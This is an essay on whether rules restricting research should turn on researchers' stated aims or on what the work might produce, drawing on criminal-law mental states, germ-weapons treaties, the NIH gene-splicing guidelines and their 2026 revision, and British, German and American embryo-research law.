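# Regulating research by its possible by-products rather than its stated aims

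## What a rule about research can look at

Governments restrict some scientific research because of what it might produce, such as a germ that could start an epidemic or a computer program with abilities nobody can control. Lawmakers must choose which fact about a project triggers the restriction. This can be what the researcher says the work is for or what the work might produce, whatever its purpose. Lawmakers have used both approaches since the 1970s, in areas from weapons treaties to embryo research. They now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), where developers who train a large model sometimes find abilities in it that they never aimed for.

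Suppose two laboratories run the same experiment on the same virus, one to make a vaccine and the other to make a weapon. An inspector watching the experiments could not tell them apart. Good intentions also don't prevent accidents. In either laboratory, the virus may turn out more dangerous than anyone expected, or infect a technician who carries it home.

Biodefence programmes come close to this in practice. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, points out that defending against a biological agent requires understanding how it infects and how it evades the immune system, and that making a new weapon would require the same knowledge. In 2004 the deputy director of a planned American biodefence centre summarised its tasks in a list of verbs that began with "acquire" and ended with "disperse". Enemark observes that an offensive programme could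 use the same list.

A stated aim is the purpose that a researcher declares for a project. A by-product is a result or property, other than the aim, that a project may produce, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A trigger is the fact that brings a project under a legal rule. The trigger determines only which projects the rule covers. The rule may then ban those projects, or it may require a licence, a safety review or a written plan.

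### Five triggers

Lawmakers have five main triggers to choose from, and each makes a different demand on the regulator's knowledge.

| Trigger | What the regulator must know | When the regulator can know it | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | What the research is for | Before work starts, if the declaration is honest | The researcher |
| Foreseeable-outcome test | What informed people would expect the research might produce | Before work starts, as a prediction | Specialists in the field, usually including the researcher |
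| Measured-result test | What the research has in fact produced | After the result exists | Whoever ran the measurement, usually the laboratory |
| List | Whether the project involves a named material, organism, technique or technical parameter | Usually before work starts | The laboratory and its suppliers |
| Input proxy | How much the project uses of some measurable input that stands in for risk | Before or during the work | The laboratory and whoever sells the input |

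A purpose test is the hardest kind of rule to apply, because regulators can't observe intent directly. Inspectors have to infer it from signs such as odd quantities or unexplained secrecy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* argues that judging whether a country complies with the treaty banning germ weapons often means judging its intent, because the same equipment serves medicine and war.

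A regulator applying a foreseeable-outcome test needs a forecast. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a workshop where officials and scholars discussed rules that set a required outcome and let the firm choose the method. Participants thought such rules worked well where an inspector could measure the outcome, as with a monitor on a smokestack. Nobody can measure a rare catastrophe in advance, so regulators of nuclear plants have to rely on models. One participant worried that firms would drift into "legitimate self-delusion" about what their own models showed. This worry applies at least as strongly to research, because the person best placed to forecast an experiment's result is often the person who wants to run it.

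A measured-result test doesn't require regulators to predict what research will produce, but the dangerous thing may already exist by the time the test applies. It often takes the form of a stopping rule, which requires researchers to halt and report when a specified result appears. Because such a rule applies only to what researchers find, it gives laboratories a reason not to look, so it needs to be paired with a duty to check for that result.

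Lists are cruder and much cheaper to enforce. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, notes that fire regulators require sprinklers in hotels but do not usually limit how much wood a hotel may store in its basement. They can judge the value of a sprinkler fairly confidently and check for it quickly. But a rule that names a technique will cover some harmless uses of it and miss dangerous work done another way. In plant breeding, for example, *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* explains that some edited plants are indistinguishable from conventionally bred ones, yet a law triggered by the technique covers only the edited ones. Canada instead regulates plants with novel traits, however the breeder obtained them. This approach handles new techniques better, although, according to *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, officials may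 have to examine applications one by one to decide which plants the law covers.

Regulating inputs as a proxy for outputs works best when the inputs determine the outputs. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the example of carbon dioxide, where a regulator who knows the relevant inputs can calculate the emissions without a detector. Few research inputs determine their outputs this way. Some AI laws use the computing power spent on training a model as a trigger, but it is at best loosely related to what the model will be able to do.

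Lawmakers can also combine triggers. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which an accident at a chemical plant killed more than 2,000 people, the United States wrote a workplace rule for firms that use more than a specified amount of a listed chemical. The rule uses a list and an input proxy to determine which firms it covers, but those firms must then work out what could go wrong and plan against it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that compulsory planning makes most sense where the regulator cannot cheaply measure the harm and the firms differ too much for a single prescription. Research fits that description fairly well. But a laboratory can write an excellent plan and then do little to carry it out, so someone still has to check its work against the plan.

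### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers have long had to decide how much a person's aims should matter when something bad happens. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) gives the most useful statement of their answer. The institute, a body of American lawyers, adopted the code in 1962 as a template for legislators, and by the institute's count it influenced thirty-four state criminal codes. It sorts states of mind into four, from most to least blameworthy, and separately covers liability that requires no guilty state of mind.

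Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is their "conscious object". A person acts knowingly when aware that the result is "practically certain", even if they do not want it. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Negligence means being unaware of such a risk when one should have been aware of it. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Under strict liability, which the code calls absolute liability, the prosecutor need not prove any of these states of mind. The code largely confines it to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

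The purpose test corresponds to purpose, the highest level of culpability. It doesn't cover a researcher who wants to make a vaccine, even if they are practically certain that the work will also produce a more dangerous virus. The foreseeable-outcome test corresponds mainly to negligence, because it depends on what informed people would expect, not on what the researcher had in mind. A researcher who saw the danger and carried on acted recklessly, or knowingly if the result was practically certain.

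Lists, input proxies and measured-result tests apply strict liability, at least in deciding which projects are covered. A project is covered because of what it contains, uses or has produced, whatever the researchers know or intend. Once researchers have seen a dangerous result, though, carrying on is no longer innocent, because they know about the danger. The *Model Penal Code* also covers people who avoid finding out. Where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, being aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not.

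In a 1994 case about a firearms statute, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that offences requiring no guilty mind "generally are disfavored". That is a good reason not to imprison a scientist for a surprising result, but a much weaker reason not to require a permit, or a pause and a phone call to the regulator. A legislature can impose a duty to report whatever the scientist knew or intended, and reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly ignore that duty.

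Under the code, a law against reckless conduct also covers people who act on purpose, because a higher state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. A law that requires purpose does not cover the reckless. Purpose still matters in judging recklessness, since the court considers the "nature and purpose" of the conduct when deciding whether a risk was unjustifiable. A risk that is acceptable in the search for a vaccine may be indefensible in a publicity stunt. A rule about foreseeable outcomes can therefore take account of a good aim without treating it as a complete excuse.

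### A thousand projects

Suppose a funding agency receives 1,000 proposals. No applicant has or declares a harmful aim, but ten of the projects carry a real chance of a dangerous result.

If the agency applies a purpose test, it flags no projects, so it wastes nobody's time but misses all ten. Better lie detection would not help, because nobody is lying about their aims.

Suppose the agency sets up a risk review, and the reviewers catch 80% of the risky projects and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They flag 8 of the 10 risky projects and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 14% of the flagged projects are risky, and many of the researchers running the others will object loudly.

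Most of the reviewers' flags are wrong because harmless projects outnumber risky ones by 99 to 1, not because the reviewers are especially careless. With so many harmless projects, even a small error rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If the reviewers caught all ten risky projects in 1,000 but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 17% of their flags would be right. If they still caught only eight but wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, about 45% would be right. An agency that wants to keep scientists' support should focus on clearing harmless projects quickly.

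Whether the review is worth having depends on the stakes. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one proposal, *c* the cost of holding up one harmless project, and *H* the expected net harm of letting one risky project go ahead. If every correct flag prevents the harm, the review pays for itself when

8*H* > 1,000*r* + 50*c*, or *H* > 125*r* + 6.25*c*.

A rule based on research's possible by-products would clearly cover a project that might start a pandemic, even if the chance is small, but not one whose worst outcome is a ruined batch of cells.

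The review still misses two risky projects, which now go ahead with official approval. If each has a one-in-ten chance of yielding the dangerous result, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them will. A stopping rule is the natural way to catch what the review misses, and it would interrupt little research. At the same odds, all ten risky projects together would yield one dangerous result on average, so a stopping rule with an accurate test would halt about one project in the thousand. Shavell makes the same point about accident law. Most dangerous behaviour never hurts anyone, so he guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they didn't wait for an injury. But a new pathogen could harm many more people than a driver's mistake usually does.

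### Arguments for each approach

Defenders of purpose tests can appeal to the old intuition that blame depends on intent. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the crime of stealing government property requires criminal intent, and that Congress had not removed this requirement merely by failing to mention it. The Court wrote that the link between punishment and a guilty mind is almost as instinctive as a child's "But I didn't mean to".

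The other main argument for a purpose test is that it protects open inquiry, because it leaves honest scientists alone and no official has to guess where their work will lead. The physicist Percy Bridgman expressed a strong form of this view in 1947, calling artificial limits on the tools or subject matter of science "unthinkable". Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, replies that nobody treats knowledge as worth any sacrifice. If people did, they would hand over their children for chemical testing, which might be the best way to learn how the chemicals affect the body. She adds that ordinary morality already holds people responsible for things they did not intend, as when a farmer burns off a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire and it spreads.

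This seems right, and it also weakens the argument from blame, since criminal law punishes recklessness and sometimes negligence. But it does not follow that the state should license experiments. Douglas is writing about what scientists owe other people, and she warns that scientists who refuse to think about consequences will lose autonomy to outsiders who do it for them. She also thinks it is easier to say what a scientist should have foreseen than what an ordinary citizen should have, because scientists belong to close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. That holds for dangers the community has discussed, but it is little help with a result that surprises the whole field.

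One argument for outcome tests is that they cover accidents, such as the one at the vaccine laboratory in the opening example, which a purpose test would miss. Another is that applicants cannot avoid them by describing a project's aim in attractive language. This second advantage is less secure, because applicants can also write attractive risk assessments. It is strongest when the trigger is a result that someone independent has measured.

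There is also an economic argument for acting early. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares safety rules with lawsuits after the event on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge usually favours waiting, since a laboratory understands its own work better than an official does. Ability to pay can favour acting early. Shavell gives an example in which an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and carries a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth doing. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters them only if they have assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels a gain of 50. If they pay a certain penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50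 are enough. No laboratory could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit will deter laboratories less than it should.

Scholars disagree about how far to take this. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* argues that most earlier writers preferred governments to act after the event, when they know much more, and overlooked how much can be lost by waiting when limited-liability firms cause the harm. Shavell favours acting both before and after the event, so that one method fills the gaps in the other. Evidence from practice is thin. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked specialists around the world for systematic studies comparing outcome-based rules with other kinds, and found none.

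## Weapons treaties judge purpose and gene-splicing rules judge possible harm, 1972 to 1982

Governments tried both approaches on the same science in the 1970s. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, bans germ weapons, and the ban depends on purpose. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued safety rules for gene splicing that depended on what an experiment might produce, however good its aim.

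### The general purpose criterion

States began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. In Article I they promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

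This is a purpose test, but its wording includes things an outsider can check. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, sums it up as a test of type, quantity and purpose. A claim to be testing a vaccine is plausible from the head of a laboratory with a few vials of anthrax, but not from the head of a factory with a tonne of it.

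The treaty names no germs. A ban on named germs would have hampered vaccine makers, who need them, and a weapons programme could have switched to an unlisted germ. Specialists already thought of these weapons partly in terms of intent. A 1970 World Health Organization report, which Tuzmukhamedov presumes the negotiators took into account, described them as agents "intended for use in war".

Article I also leaves out research. Britain's draft treaty of July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces, would have banned "research aimed at production" of germ weapons. That clause was gone by August 1971, when the Soviet Union and the United States introduced identical texts. The ban therefore does not cover research until it becomes development, and the treaty does not define the boundary between them, which is hard to draw. *Research and Development in (C) BW* examines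 whether anyone can reliably separate basic research from applied, civil from military, and offensive from defensive. A ban on research with a hostile aim would have depended on separating offensive from defensive work at a stage when an inspector might find little besides notebooks.

The British draft was also stronger on enforcement. It would have let a country that believed it was under germ attack ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. Under the final treaty, complaints go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Although the new text covered less on research and enforcement, a British minister told Parliament in November 1971 that it covered "much the same ground" as the old one (Hansard, 1971).

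The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began to sign in January 1993, also judges chemicals by their purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty also has three schedules, which list chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is on the least restrictive schedule because the plastics industry uses it in bulk.

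The schedules guide inspectors, but a chemical doesn't have to be listed to count as a weapon. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. Under the treaty it was still a banned chemical weapon because of what the attackers meant to do with it. Inspectors had no listing that directed them to look for Novichok agents until member states added them to the schedules in 2019.

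### Checking a declared purpose

The Soviet Union helped write the germ weapons treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. It then built a vast secret germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. Some of its institutes did genuine medical work, which made the cover more convincing.

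In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat's programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts toured several of its sites in January 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing germ aerosols, but their hosts insisted that the work was peaceful. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

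The Soviet programme plainly broke the treaty, because no vaccine maker needs germs in the quantities that its factories could produce. But outsiders had no right to inspect those factories. As Tuzmukhamedov points out, the convention has no system of verification, unlike other arms treaties of its time. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked compliance with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and satellites could count missiles, but satellite images cannot show what a fermenter is for. The convention does have a formal complaint procedure, but according to an encyclopedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has ever used it, in 2022, to pursue a debunked claim about germ weapons in Ukraine.

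The dispute over American biodefence was a different kind of problem, because it would have remained even if everyone had told the truth. In September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three secret projects:

- The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs.
- A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had run it with harmless bacteria.
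- Pentagon officials planned to recreate a strain of anthrax, first made by Russian scientists, that might defeat the American vaccine.

American officials called all three projects defensive. Critics replied that the treaty allows germs for protective purposes but has no such exception for delivery equipment, so the bomblet was illegal whatever the motive. Officials could answer that the clause covers only equipment designed for hostile use, and that they had designed this bomblet for study. The treaty's wording allows either reading.

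Other governments had little information about these projects. The treaty's members had agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their biodefence programmes, but critics complained that the United States had left these projects out of its declarations. Negotiations on an inspection system had collapsed that summer, after the United States rejected the draft. Inspectors could have confirmed that the bomblet existed and that the factory was small, but they could not have settled whether building a weapon to study it counts as protection, which depends on what the rule means. One partial answer is to compare a project's scale and methods with its declared purpose, as courts have since done for other kinds of research.

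Defenders of the criterion can reasonably reply that a rule about purpose never goes out of date. Scientists first reported gene splicing in 1972, after diplomats had finished writing the treaty. In 1975 the biologist David Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the treaty banned using the technique to make weapons. The agency's general counsel replied that such use "clearly falls within the scope" of the treaty, in a letter quoted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). The treaty did not have to be amended to cover the technique, and Tuzmukhamedov notes that no member had proposed any amendment by early 2021.

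In the negotiations that began in 1995, Russian diplomats argued that a new protocol should define the treaty's key terms and specify which activities it allowed (Ward 2004). Ward thinks the demand was unnecessary and suspects a hidden motive. A precise definition would have shown weapons makers how to stay just within the rules. The criterion's vagueness is useful for deciding what the treaty covers, but it is a serious weakness when someone has to prove a breach.

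### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

The first gene splicers worried about accidents in laboratories with peaceful aims, which a weapons ban could do nothing about. Gene splicing, formally called recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from two organisms and puts the result into a living cell, which copies it. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Scientists feared that they might unknowingly give such a bacterium the ability to make a toxin or spread a cancer virus.

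Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. In July 1974 an academy committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter urging scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type would have given bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. Another would have joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The moratorium was voluntary and applied regardless of what the experimenter hoped to learn.

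About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. Most were scientists, and four were lawyers. In their summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended that most experiments go ahead, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

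The scientists had almost no data, so they reasoned from general biology. NIH later stressed that nobody knew of any hazardous organism created by gene splicing. DNA from a warm-blooded animal seemed riskier than DNA from a frog because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues therefore wanted moderate-risk safeguards for experiments with random pieces of mammal DNA and accepted low-risk safeguards for most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals.

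NIH turned these recommendations into detailed and stricter rules, the NIH Guidelines of June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Conjectured hazard | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Standard laboratory practice on open benches |
| P2 | Low | Limited access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that throws up a lot of fine droplets |
| P3 | Moderate | Separation from public areas, inward airflow and safety cabinets for all open vessels |
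| P4 | High | An isolated building or zone with airlocks, showers, sealed walls and treatment of waste and exhaust air |

A second, biological safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, for example because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes three grades of this protection. The first was an ordinary laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12. For the higher grades, scientists weakened the strain further and had to give NIH data on how well it survived.

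NIH also expected competition to remove most escaped bacteria, because extra DNA usually slows a cell's growth. It calculated that if altered bacteria made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their natural rivals, their share would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or little more than a week if they divided every hour. A gene for antibiotic resistance could reverse the advantage by helping the altered bacteria survive wherever people used the drug. This is one reason resistance genes had worried the scientists from the start.

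Reviewers weighed ten factors to assign an experiment to a level. These included how dangerous the organism that supplied the DNA was, how closely it was related to humans, how thoroughly the researcher had purified the DNA, and how well the host could survive in nature. None of the ten concerned the purpose of the experiment.

The Guidelines barred researchers from splicing DNA from organisms that posed more than a low risk, and from deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment. The Asilomar scientists had already advised against working with toxin genes, and against growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

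The Guidelines combined two triggers. They covered projects that used a named technique, recombinant DNA, and set each project's requirements according to a forecast of the harm it might cause.

The NIH Guidelines were also not quite law. NIH could cut off funding to a laboratory that broke them, and other federal agencies adopted them, but private companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, Talbot reports, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some local governments went further. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted P3 and P4 work for six months and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research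 proceed, essentially under the NIH Guidelines with a few additions. The council then made those rules binding in the city.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH began to loosen the Guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the containment levels for most experiments, exempted those that seemed least hazardous, and set up a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

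Part of the evidence was expert opinion from a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

The only way to test directly whether a spliced organism was dangerous was to make one. *Trust in Science* recounts that Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant at Asilomar, asked how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, the team of NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli* K-12. They then fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. If splicing could turn a harmless bacterium into a carrier of viral disease, these mice should have caught polyoma.

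They did not, according to results the team published in 1979. Some preparations made from bacterial viruses with two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Most biologists found this reassuring, but Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in the journal Nature that such experiments left some risks untested. Their objection was fair, since the team had used one virus and one species of bacterium. Still, the team had picked a test in which the feared outcome would have been easy to see, and the most obvious route to it had not produced it.

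The timing is less reassuring, because NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978, before the team published its results and before NIH proposed a formal risk-assessment programme in April 1979. The agency was relying largely on expert judgement, as it had when it wrote the strict version.

Experience later supported that judgement. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of spliced clones (batches of identical cells) with no demonstrated hazard. If a million independent trials produce no harm, the chance of harm in each is probably below about three in a million. The laboratory record supports a weaker conclusion, because many of the clones resembled each other and few laboratories were looking for subtle effects. It also provides little evidence about the barred experiments, because scientists who followed the rules were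 not doing them.

In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money and still required advance review of certain experiments. In June 1982 the committee also considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop germ weapons. Johnson reports that it decided against this because the weapons treaty already covered such work. The Guidelines thus dealt with accidents in well-meant research and left hostile aims to the treaty.

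The treaty's text has never changed, while NIH revised the Guidelines about every three months between December 1978 and August 1982. A rule based on forecasts has to change as the forecasts improve. The first version of the Guidelines was too strict, and scientists worked for several years under precautions that most of them came to think unnecessary. But the Guidelines were fairly easy to correct, partly because they were a condition of funding and not a statute.

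### What Asilomar left out

Critics also complained that the Asilomar organisers had limited the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside germ warfare and the genetic alteration of people. The historian Susan Wright later argued that this narrow agenda helped scientists keep control of the issue by making it look like a technical problem that only they could solve. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

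The omitted questions were known at the time. *A Controversy On Tape* describes people wondering whether it was right to move genes between species at all, and whether the technique would lead to genetic engineering of humans. In 1976, NIH acknowledged that altering human heredity would raise serious moral and social problems, but left them for later discussion.

The narrow scope had advantages, because scientists who disagreed about the ethics of altering people could still agree on lab precautions such as airlocks. A broader meeting might have settled nothing. Kennedy's complaint seems stronger than the one about subject matter, because an escaped bacterium could harm outsiders as much as it could harm scientists. NIH later addressed part of his complaint. The 1978 revision reserved at least six of the 25 seats on its advisory committee for people with expertise in fields such as law, public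 attitudes and the environment, and required at least two outside members on every local safety committee.

Another, longer-lasting limitation was that the Guidelines applied to a technique, so they covered a harmless bacterium with a spliced gene but not a dangerous, unaltered natural virus. Other rules came to govern some of that work, including separate policies since the 2010s on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. But the Guidelines themselves remained tied to recombinant DNA and, later, synthetic DNA and RNA.

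NIH now proposes to replace them. In slides for a public meeting in February 2026, NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) described a move from "technique-based" to "risk-based" oversight, on the ground that risk does not depend only on the technique. The agency published a draft policy in August. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover biomedical laboratory research that poses a "known or potential risk to human health" and involves at least one of the following:

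- natural germs that cause human disease;
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants;
- toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease) and similar proteins;
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of these.

The draft combines a foreseeable-outcome test with a list, and coverage still does not depend on the researcher's purpose. The list is so broad that coverage will often depend on the word "potential", so local safety committees will need to use considerable judgement. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, including work funded by others.

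The draft would cut delays for low-risk work. According to a table comparing the old and new rules (NIH, 2026), one committee member or a small group could approve certain classes of experiment for the whole committee. Fewer people would have a chance to notice a mistake. NIH would still have to approve the first request to use weaker containment for germs in the two most dangerous of its four risk groups.

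The draft would also require institutions to tell NIH about any confirmed or possible infection caught in the laboratory, any escape that could endanger the community, and every incident at the two highest containment levels. They would have to post all incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that need not go to NIH. These requirements depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents, but they would give regulators evidence about which forecasts were wrong, which regulators in 1976 almost entirely lacked.

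NIH accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and had planned to publish a final version that autumn. The policy would take effect six months after publication.

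## Embryo research limits by purpose, by stage and by what grows, from 1984

In July 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF often leaves clinics with more embryos than their patients need, and scientists wanted to study them. The containment rules that NIH had designed for gene splicing did not help regulate this work, because embryo research can go too far without anything escaping from the laboratory. An embryo continues to develop for as long as a scientist can keep it alive, whatever the purpose of the research.

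Some governments responded with laws about the purpose for which an embryo is created, and others limited how far it may develop. Scientists have since used stem cells to grow embryo-like structures, which the drafters of most of these laws did not anticipate.

### The 14-day rule

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and embryo research. Its 1984 report, the Warnock Report, recommended letting licensed scientists study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. An American government ethics board had suggested the same limit in 1979.

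At about day 14, a band of cells called the primitive streak forms and marks the line of the future body. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee took account of this and of the embryo's inability to feel pain, but did not believe an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. It wanted a compromise that let some research proceed.

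The committee set the limit as a number of days because people could check it. Warnock later remarked that everyone can count to fourteen. Development is continuous, and the report conceded that no stage matters more than the others, but it held that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

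Parliament nearly chose a purpose test instead. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned creating or keeping an IVF embryo except to help a particular woman have a child. The bill then ran out of parliamentary time.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 adopted Warnock's limit. No licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time the embryo is frozen. The maximum penalty for breaking this rule is ten years in prison.

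The limit requires research to stop when the primitive streak is observed or after a set number of days, whichever comes first. The day limit applies even if nobody sees the streak, so a laboratory cannot avoid stopping by not looking for the streak.

The Act also contains a purpose test. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the Act created, may license a project only if it seems necessary or desirable for a purpose on a statutory list. The original list covered infertility treatment, congenital disease, miscarriage, contraception and the detection of genetic abnormalities in embryos. The HFEA must also be satisfied that the project needs to use embryos. It can license research into the causes of miscarriage but not cosmetics testing, and even licensed research must stop by day 14.

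The stage limit has restricted embryologists more than the list of permitted purposes has. Parliament has never changed the 14-day limit, but in 2001 it added purposes to the list so that scientists could use embryos in stem cell research. One of them was increasing knowledge about how embryos develop, which covers most of what an embryologist might want to do.

### Creating embryos for research in Germany and under the Oviedo Convention

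Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in December 1990, six weeks after the British Act became law. The German law makes it a crime to fertilise an egg for any purpose other than starting a pregnancy in the woman who produced it. It is also a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation, or to let it develop outside the body except to bring about a pregnancy. The maximum penalty for these offences is three years in prison. The restrictions on research are the same for a one-day-old embryo as for a 13-day-old one.

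A purpose test is easier to apply in a fertility clinic than in a weapons inspection, because a clinic that fertilises an egg to start a pregnancy has a patient and a treatment plan. But aims can still be mixed, since some couples want a pregnancy only if the embryo is free of a genetic disease. In 2010 Germany's highest criminal court had to decide whether testing embryos for such a disease was legal under the Act.

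The German law also left scientists dependent on embryos destroyed elsewhere. They could not make embryonic stem cells, so in 2002 the German parliament let them import cells for important research under permit. The cells must come from lines created abroad before a cut-off date, now May 1, 2007. The date is meant to ensure that German demand does not lead anyone to destroy another embryo.

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine that opened for signature in 1997, prohibits the "creation of human embryos for research purposes" in Article 18(2). The rest of the article lets each country decide whether to allow research on other embryos, provided that the law gives them "adequate protection". About thirty countries have ratified the convention. Britain, which allows scientists to create embryos for research, has not signed it, and neither has Germany,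 where critics thought it too permissive.

Article 18(2) can treat two identical embryos differently. National law may let scientists study and then destroy a spare embryo from a couple's fertility treatment, but the treaty forbids them to create an identical embryo for the same study. Defenders reply that the couple created their embryo to give it a chance of life, while the scientist would create one only to use it. That is a moral difference for people who think motives matter, but the study would destroy the embryo in either case.

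The distinction also gives researchers a reason to want clinics to produce spares. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, tries to stop them from acting on it. Under its guidelines, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), researchers may not ask a fertility team to create more embryos than the patient's treatment requires. Wherever possible, the doctor treating the patient should not be the scientist who wants the embryos. This separation makes the declared purpose more believable, because the person who decides how many eggs to fertilise does not benefit from a surplus.

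### The two limbs of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment

The United States has no general federal law against embryo research. Instead, since 1996 Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to limit which embryo research federal health money can pay for. The clause is called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, after congressmen Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker.

Its first part bars federal money for "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes", which is a purpose test like Article 18(2). The second part bars money for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what federal rules allow for fetuses in the womb. This second test depends on what happens to the embryos, whatever the research is for.

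Suppose a scientist tests a gentler culture fluid on spare IVF embryos, hoping that every one survives. The first limb does not apply, because the embryos were created for fertility treatment. The second applies if the scientist knows that the fluid might harm them. Because "knowingly" requires awareness only of the risk, the scientist's state of mind is closer to what the *Model Penal Code* calls recklessness. Unlike the code, the amendment makes no allowance for good reasons to take the risk. The clause specifies no state of mind for research that destroys embryos.
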